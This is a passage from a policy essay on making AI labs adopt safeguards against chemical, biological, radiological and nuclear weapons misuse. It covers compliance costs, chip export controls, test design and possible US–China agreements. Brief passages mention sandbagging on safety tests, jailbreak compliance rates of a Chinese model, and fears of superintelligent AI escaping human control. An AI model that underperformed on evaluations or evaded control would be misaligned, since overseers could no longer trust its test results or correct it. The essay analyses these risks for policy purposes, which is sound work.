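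OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and that policymakers would have to build most of the institutions the proposal needs. Anthropic admits that its own plan has a similar problem, because a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

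### Rules that age and companies that benefit

A law that requires a specific safeguard may still be in force after that safeguard is outdated. If a legislature had required Anthropic's early 2025 screening system, every lab would have had to keep using a design that Anthropic replaced with a much cheaper one about a year later.

Amodei says that Anthropic has had this problem with its own policy. When the company sets requirements in advance, he writes, measures that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are left out. A company can rewrite its policy within weeks, as Anthropic did repeatedly in 2026, but a legislature usually can't change a law that quickly.

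This objection is strong against the fourth duty but weaker against the third. A law could require labs to stop skilled attackers from getting detailed answers to a set of CBRN questions, and let each lab choose how. Tests go out of date too, but an agency can replace a question set more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. However, a deadlocked legislature could let a useful CBRN safeguard rule lapse.

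Frazier also warns that high compliance costs favour established companies. Anthropic could be suspected of seeking this advantage, since it already bears many of these costs. But its proposal exempts companies below the revenue and spending thresholds, so the new costs would fall mostly on other large companies. Frazier reports that start-ups dispute that such exemptions fully protect them. A large customer may, for instance, demand the same documents from every supplier, exempt or not.

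The exemptions also leave a gap, because an attacker could misuse a model whatever its developer's revenue. When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. One answer is to require a cheap first test from every developer and impose the heavier duties only on models that do well on it. On the earlier estimate, an expert would need about 66 hours to read a model's answers to the BioTIER prompts it should refuse. At $100 an hour, that would cost $6,600, which even a small company could afford. The regulator would still have to watch for sandbagging.

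### Estimates of the cost of compliance

Most published estimates measure the cost of paperwork. The US Commerce Department once proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company, or about $34,000 a year at the $100.61 an hour he quotes for lawyers. Trade groups called the official figure far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year, though the rule did not obviously apply to her firm.

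Rinehart then asked three AI models to play a compliance officer and estimate the first-year hours. Claude gave 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. He concludes that official figures tend to be too low, but for this rule one of the three answers was below the official figure and another was close to it. Nobody has checked these answers against the hours a real company spent, so they mainly show how uncertain the number is. Official estimates also have a poor record. Rinehart cites a review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by over 12 million hours.

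The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gives a much larger figure for state AI laws, claiming that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of a CBRN rule.

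The next table combines the paperwork figures with costs from earlier examples. It assumes that inference takes half of revenue, that each new model raises revenue by 20%, and that testing delays four releases a year by two weeks each.

| Duty | Basis | Company with $2 billion in revenue | Company with $10 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose a plan | $34,000 to $815,500 a year | Up to 0.04% of revenue | 0.3% to 8% |
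| Submit to an audit | Six auditors, $1.5 million a year | 0.08% | 15% |
| Pass a test | Revenue lost to delay | 3% | 3% |
| Run a classifier | 1% to 5% of inference costs | 0.5% to 2.5% | 0.5% to 2.5% |

The audit figure is too high for the small company, which would not need six auditors. But paperwork and audits cost about the same for companies of any size, while delay and classifiers cost more as a company grows, which supports the industry's complaint. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the head of the same trade group argues that differing state rules are hardest on small businesses and may lead some to withdraw from a state. For a company above the $500 million threshold, paperwork and six auditors together would cost less than half a percent of revenue. The delay from testing would cost several times as much, so a regulator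 could help labs more by testing quickly than by shortening its forms.

### Reaching foreign labs through their customers

A government can require safeguards from any company that sells in its territory, wherever the company is based. The EU already requires them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It could also require them from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops models and has foreign business to lose because it sells cloud computing abroad.

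A lab that disliked the rule could leave the market or comply only there. Because a classifier works on one request at a time, the lab could screen only requests from Paris, and an attacker there could avoid screening by disguising his location. Filtering the training data is harder to confine to one country, since the lab would have to train a second model to offer an unfiltered version elsewhere. A rule that works through market access therefore has more effect abroad when it covers training data.

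The method is weakest against a lab that gives its model away. DeepSeek could close its European service and leave its open-weight models on download sites, where European companies could still get them. The EU's strictest duties apply to open-weight models above the threshold, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but an order would not delete copies people already had.

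Threatening to exclude a company from a market also works only if the company wants to sell there. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused customers in China and Chinese-controlled companies anywhere, according to Chhabra's (2025) testimony to the US Senate, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Beijing therefore could not pressure Anthropic by threatening to shut it out of the Chinese market.

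### Withholding the chips

The United States has a stronger hold on Chinese labs through the chips they need. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that the American industry probably made a hundred times as many. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with the labs that chip controls restrain, but it also quotes Chinese executives who complain about the chip shortage.

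The controls most affect labs that train large models and can't get enough chips at home, such as DeepSeek. These labs have several ways around the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic says American officials and journalists have reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. A lab can also make do with fewer chips by distilling an American model.

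Enforcement has been slow and policy has changed direction. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra urged the government not to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. That same month, the government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approved chips would be enough for 88 clusters of the size used in the worked training example.

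Export controls on chips don't require labs to add safeguards, and a lab can't regain access to chips by adding them. The shortage may even discourage some safeguards. A classifier that takes 5% of a lab's inference compute is harder to justify when the lab already has too little to serve its customers. Such a lab also has a reason to release open weights, since users then supply their own chips. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

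### Attaching conditions to chips and rented computing

The United States could create the missing incentive by letting a foreign lab buy or rent advanced chips on condition that it filters its training data, passes a CBRN test and runs a classifier on its service. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are the clearest candidates. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that both train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal at the time because American law controlled the sale of chips but not their remote use.

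On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals. Congress was also considering several proposals for the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese labs use them remotely. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. The measures Lau and colleagues describe concern who uses the chips and where, so a condition about CBRN safeguards would apparently be new.

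The cost should not deter a lab that needs the chips, since filtering and testing added only about 1% to the compute in the worked example. Even if the lab also had to pay for a classifier, access to better hardware could be worth the expense.

Conditions on renting chips are hard to enforce after training, because a lab that has trained a model on rented American chips can copy it to its own Chinese chips and run it there without a classifier. The cloud company could refuse to rent to the lab again, but only if someone discovered the breach. The copied model would keep the effects of data filtering, which is another reason to favour conditions on training. A lab could also rent through a front company or split the work between providers. A strict condition might lead it to use Chinese chips for everything, and the United States would then lose its leverage.

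### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can look for evidence that a foreign lab is evading a rule without the lab's permission. They are most useful for detecting activity that leaves traces outside the lab, such as chip purchases. They would find it much harder to learn whether a classifier had run on every exchange.

Ordinary testing, which doesn't require espionage, may work better for that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found that a DeepSeek model released in 2025 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic reports this result and a later assessment in which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot refused CBRN requests far less often than leading American models.

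To bind a lab, the government needs a penalty as well as knowledge. One such penalty is a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over suspected chip smuggling, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce put the company on the list only on 23 November 2026. In the meantime, a lab that rented from such a company could have trained several models. Such penalties could hurt DeepSeek or Moonshot if they depended on American technology, but a lab that used only Chinese chips and sold only in China would have much less to lose.

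### Whether a large American lead would be enough

Some of these difficulties would matter less if foreign labs were far behind. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in its chip controls and stopping foreign labs from copying American models. It says a close race pressures companies to release models before they are safe and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic does not claim that a lead would make domestic rules sufficient, and it supports talks with Chinese experts on safety. But if the lead were large enough, a government might be tempted to regulate only its own labs.

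American labs could adopt CBRN safeguards and stay ahead of Chinese labs even if their lead were much smaller. In the worked example, filtering and testing added about 15 days, and Anthropic itself says American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. A longer lead might help with measures that cause longer delays, such as a long pause in development. But it would not affect the race among American labs, which would need a domestic law in any case.

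Protecting the public is harder, because a lead only delays an unguarded model. Suppose American labs reach a dangerous level of ability in biology in January 2027 and guard it well. Attackers could get that ability from foreign open-weight models in May 2027 if those models are four months behind, or in January 2029 if they are 24 months behind. If unguarded models added one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, the extra 20 months would avoid about 1.7 percentage points of risk. After that, the yearly risk would be the same as without the lead, unless society had used the time to improve its defences.

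The time would be valuable if governments used it well. Panjabi wants stricter screening where people obtain synthetic DNA, equipment and laboratory access, all of which an attacker still needs. Disease surveillance and stockpiles would help too, though Anthropic says such measures take years to build. A lead of 12 to 24 months may not be long enough to finish them.

Whether chip controls could produce such a lead is also uncertain. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a lab with one eleventh of the compute would be about three and a half years behind. If it fell by two thirds every year, the lag would be just over two years. Chinese labs are much closer than that now, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, offshore data centres and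 copying. But Chinese researchers' own ideas may explain more of their progress than Anthropic allows, and the American advantage in chips is spread across several companies and many customers. Tighter controls would widen the gap only to the extent that Anthropic's explanation is right.

A lead that depends on chip controls can also shrink when the policy changes. If the sales approved by the Commerce Department had gone ahead, Chinese companies would have received hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, even though the US government said it wanted to win the AI race. The sales would have reduced the lead that was supposed to make a domestic safety law sufficient, without any change to the law itself.

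Downloadable models are a problem even with a secure lead, because a model can be good enough for an attacker without being the best. Anthropic observes that Chinese labs seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. If that continues, an unguarded copy of a strong Chinese model might take longer to reach the public, since the lab would have to release it or someone would have to steal it. The lab could also run a classifier, though American law could not require it to.

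An American law could forbid OpenAI or Meta from publishing the weights of a model that failed a CBRN test, but it would have no direct force over a model published in China. The government could order American hosting sites to remove such a model and punish American companies that ran it, but an attacker could still download it from a foreign site and run it on a single server.

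## What an international agreement would need

The United States needs Beijing's consent to apply a rule on CBRN safeguards to models made in China, and Beijing is unlikely to agree unless American labs accept the same rule.

Amodei, who exempts bioweapons from his general doubts about cooperation on AI, cites the existing treaties against developing them as a precedent. The case for an agreement limited to CBRN safeguards has three premises:

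1. Rival states fear bioterrorism enough to act against it.
2. Safeguards cost a state little strategic advantage.
3. Each state can check that the other complies.

### Whether rival states share the fear

Governments have more reason than companies to prevent an attack. In the earlier example, a large AI company bore 1.4% of the harm from a pandemic. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people and over two fifths of its economic output, so they would bear a much larger share. A state also can't easily aim a contagious disease at an enemy without endangering its own population.

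China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance rather than law.

Governments' shared fear of biological weapons may not last. Amodei expects that advances in biology could make it possible to build weapons that target people of particular ancestries. A government that believed its own population was safe from such a weapon would have less reason to cooperate.

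Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an agreement on AI and bioweapons as unrealistic and sets three conditions for such an agreement. Leaders must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They must all want to act on it. The number of countries taking part must also be small, because each additional one makes a deal harder to reach. Lewis would therefore keep the talks out of the United Nations, and would not let companies join as equals.

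Lewis thinks China and Russia don't want serious talks. China worries about AI as a weapon but seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development. That is a strong objection to a halt in development but a weaker one to a rule about safeguards, because a lab can run a classifier without pausing anything. Lewis was also writing in August, a month before China agreed to a regular dialogue with the United States on AI, though agreeing to talk is much less than accepting a binding rule.

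Lewis also doubts that AI changes the threat much, because he thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, only about one novice in 17 completed the core tasks, which gives some reason to doubt that the weapons are easy to make. If making them is hard for most people, AI could remove a real obstacle. But leaders who share Lewis's view would have little reason to negotiate.

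### What a state would give up

A CBRN safeguard limits what the public can get from a model. A government can still keep an unguarded copy for its own scientists, so it loses almost no military capability by requiring the safeguard. In the worked example, the safeguard took about 1% of training compute and 15 days. If both countries required the safeguard, neither would fall behind the other.

Inspection could be a greater burden than the safeguards, because it might expose models and data to a rival's spies. Restrictions on open-weight models would also burden China more than the United States. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, to offer developing nations an alternative to expensive or closed Western systems. A rule that delayed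 open releases would weaken that offer, but it would affect the leading American labs less because they keep most of their best models closed.

The rule would also need a threshold that doesn't favor one country. Lewis warns that in talks on conventional weapons, China always proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute threshold could be just as one-sided, since the three models that Epoch AI estimates to exceed 10^26 operations are all American. A threshold based on a model's score in a CBRN test would be fairer and would track the danger more closely.

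A foreign tester can test a public AI service directly, but nobody can prove that no copy of a model exists without safeguards. The third premise therefore holds for an agreement about what companies offer the public, but not for an agreement to eliminate unguarded models.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification. The ban also covers equipment for using them as weapons. Each member must prevent these activities on its own territory. That duty could arguably extend to an AI company whose model guides someone through making a weapon, but the convention doesn't specify what governments must require of such a company.

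Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no independent inspection body. This is partly because the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors. Western governments accepted the refusal because they thought biological weapons had little military value, and the United States had already given up its own in 1969. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. According to Lewis, early proposals even considered restricting breweries.

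The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. A member of the convention that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia, China and the United States can each veto any action there.

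In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have made countries declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies. The talks collapsed that year. AI labs could make the same argument against data-centre inspections, and designers of monitoring equipment have spent much of their effort trying to answer it.

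Members tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Its mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). The group works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. It missed its first deadline for a final report in December 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions. But in August the United States also questioned the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification. It proposed deleting a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code for biologists that China supports.

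CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of the draft by the end of August. The section on verification is nearly finished, but it mostly lists what future talks might cover, so even a successful outcome would not create inspectors. Italy's ambassador warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". The group scheduled its last talks for 7 to 11 December 2026. Its report would go to a review conference in 2027, and the following conference is not due until 2032.

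CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, so a ban can evidently influence governments even when nobody can inspect them. A rule about AI safeguards would be easier to check in one respect, because a company that offers the public an unguarded model has to do so openly, while a secret weapons laboratory can stay hidden for decades.

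The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who have confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared. They have not stopped every violation. In November 2026, Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. The inspectorate had confirmed that Ukraine's investigation method met its standards, but Britain was still asking other members to support an independent inquiry into who was responsible. An AI agreement with excellent tests could also stall over establishing who was responsible for a violation.

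### Counting uranium and counting chips

Supporters of chip monitoring often compare it with nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare each operator's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb, and try to detect if that much goes missing.

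The comparison with nuclear inspections works well for the manufacture and storage of chips. As with enriched uranium, few plants can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors can count and film the chips. Both kinds of inspection have trouble with hidden sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the facilities they had been visiting. In 1997, governments agreed on stronger rules, which give inspectors wider access in countries that accept them.

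Nuclear-style inspection works badly for AI models. Stealing plutonium leaves a measurable shortfall, but copying a model leaves the original intact, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. A nuclear inspector mainly needs to know how much material there is and where it is. A chip inspector must also find out what the chips are computing, since the same chip can run a model with or without safeguards. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a stolen one may take eight. The nuclear comparison therefore supports limits on training much better than it supports rules about safeguards.

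The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor precedent for the United States and China, because both are among the five countries it allows to have nuclear weapons. The 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer one. American inspectors stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side needed to see the whole production line, and a network tap at the edge of a data centre follows the same principle. China has never accepted such an arrangement with the United States, though it admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

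### Three possible agreements

A group of willing countries could start by adopting common tests. This would fit Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their rules on biological risk, and their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against terrorists who try to build weapons with AI. He would admit other countries as they met the coalition's standards, and hopes the whole world would eventually join.

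The United States and China could agree on a rule that covered only CBRN safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something much broader, a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI that might last for decades. The four researchers, who work at MIRI, mainly fear that AI smarter than humans would escape control and cause human extinction. They treat the misuse of AI for bioweapons as an additional reason to stop.

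| | Common testing standards | US–China CBRN rule | Broad halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Willing states, probably democracies at first | The United States and China | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China |
| Duty | Test models by the same method before release | Keep public models from giving detailed help with CBRN weapons | Stop large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
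| Checks | National agencies share methods and accept one another's results | Each side tests its own labs and the other's public services | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Penalty | Loss of recognition, and perhaps of access to chips | Each side acts against its own labs, and the other may suspend benefits | Sanctions and visa bans, then stronger measures to disrupt the work |

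Common standards would be the easiest part of an agreement to start. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed a network in 2024 and have already run joint tests. If three regulators each took two weeks to test a model, one after another, a shared two-week test would save the lab four weeks. That would be worth about $30 million per release to the company with $2 billion in revenue in the earlier example. But the standards would not bind China, and a coalition that denied China chips might make Beijing less willing to sign anything else.

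The halt would restrict far more activity than a CBRN rule needs to. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and require approval for those above 10^22. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more than about 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24, so the limit on chips would make a large secret training run impractically slow.

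The halt would keep models from becoming more dangerous, but its published limits would not put safeguards on the models people already have. Someone could still run an existing open-weight model without a classifier on the eight-chip server described earlier. The main attraction of a narrow agreement is that states would not have to give up the strategic advantage they expect from better AI, but a halt would require them to. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt.

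### How a US–China rule might work

The two governments could agree that no public AI service or downloadable model may give detailed help with CBRN weapons. Labs would be free to choose their own safeguards. Each government would test its own labs using a shared method, and would test the other's public services from outside.

China already has some of the testing procedures that an agreement would need. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The forbidden questions mostly concern content that the state censors, but officials could apply the same procedure to questions about weapons. American testers could open accounts on Chinese services, but Chinese testers would need special permission to use Claude because Anthropic refuses customers in China.

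Each side could write half of the questions. The questions would have to cover dangers that both governments already know about, since a question about a method only one side knew could reveal it to the other. Questions about nuclear weapons would be especially difficult, because much of the knowledge is secret and a grader might have to reveal it to explain why an answer was dangerous. The two governments might therefore begin with biological and chemical weapons.

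A lab's own government would see the full results. The other government would receive the model's name and hash, the number of questions and the number of failures. The dangerous answers would stay with a small joint panel, because they could serve as instructions and would show a rival how to get past the safeguards. The public would learn only whether the model passed.

#### After an ambiguous finding

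A test can give the wrong result by chance. Suppose it has 400 dangerous questions, about as many as BioTIER, and a model fails if it answers more than 20 of them in detail. A well-guarded model that answers 3% of such questions on average would still fail about 1% of the time. If the two countries tested eight labs four times a year, the chance of at least one well-guarded model failing during the year would be more than one in four.

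The governments could reduce this risk by repeating the test with new questions after a first failure. The chance of wrongly failing any lab twice in a row would be less than half a percent a year. A poorly guarded model that answers 8% of the questions would still fail both tests about 97% of the time. These figures assume that the two sets of questions are equally hard and that the lab does not improve its safeguards between the tests.

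Disagreement between graders is harder to fix. American graders might count 25 dangerous answers from a Chinese model and Chinese graders only 15, perhaps because they disagree about how much detail is too much. A joint panel could review the ten disputed answers, but it might split because it has equal numbers from each side. The agreement would need a rule for a split. For example, it could require the lab to tighten its safeguards for 30 days while specialists from a country acceptable to both sides grade the answers. A wrongly accused lab would then face only a temporary restriction, and neither government would have to admit a violation.

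Governments that act on ambiguous evidence can make serious mistakes. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan based on satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis presents this as a mistaken suspicion of biological weapons, though the American claim at the time was about an ingredient of nerve gas. An AI agreement should therefore keep its first penalties small and easy to reverse.

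Neither government has many ways to penalise the other country's labs. Beijing can't put pressure on Anthropic through the Chinese market. The United States could withhold chips, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence. Each government would therefore have to punish its own labs. The United States would first need a federal law allowing it to do so, because it can't enforce a promise to Beijing against OpenAI or xAI.

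#### State weapons programmes

The rule would do little to stop a government that wanted biological weapons for itself. Its military scientists could use an unguarded model on an isolated network, and tests of public services would not reveal it. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans such programmes. Detecting them under an AI agreement would require access to military sites, which neither country is likely to grant.

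Governments also have legitimate uses for unguarded models, such as designing vaccines against likely weapons. The agreement could exempt a short list of government laboratories if they served no outside customers and protected their models against theft. Without such a list, a company could call its customers government contractors and switch off its classifier for all of them. Each side would still suspect the other's exempt laboratories, but the exemption would probably be necessary because neither government would give up its defensive research.

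#### Open-weight releases

A model offered for download would have to pass a stricter test before release than one offered as a service. Testers would retrain it to remove its refusals before testing it. If the result were ambiguous, the lab would have to delay the release until a second test settled the question. If the model were offered as a service, the lab could keep the service running and tighten its classifier.

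Most open-weight models would pass if they knew little about weapons, so China could continue to promote open-source AI. Its labs would only have to withhold models that remained dangerous after retraining, or filter their training data more thoroughly. The two governments could also order download sites they control to remove models that failed.

People would keep using the model copies they already have, and a lab in a third country could release its own model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped developing AI, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A CBRN rule would have a similar problem with any country outside it, and its members might have about as long to bring others in. Adding countries conflicts with Lewis's advice to keep the number of participants small. The United States and China could meet both needs by agreeing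 on the rule themselves before inviting other countries to join.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump's administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Sharing these methods is the closest to a CBRN rule of all the topics the governments have announced.

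The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but that the leaders had not discussed a definition. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks from AI and keep AI under human control. No public account appears to mention CBRN safeguards or say whether officials exchanged testing methods.

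Other statements that week suggest that American political consent is still missing. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and would not allow anything that controlled or stifled it. Three days earlier, his government had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. A narrow agreement with China would not prevent them from staying ahead, but Trump's words seem to rule out a binding one.

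Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the industry. In July, employees of AI labs published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter can't bind a company or a government, but it may make it easier for politicians to support a rule that the labs' own staff want.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have tariff cuts to settle and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so AI safeguards may get little time. A common set of CBRN test questions would fit within the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, and the two countries could start using it without admitting each other's inspectors.
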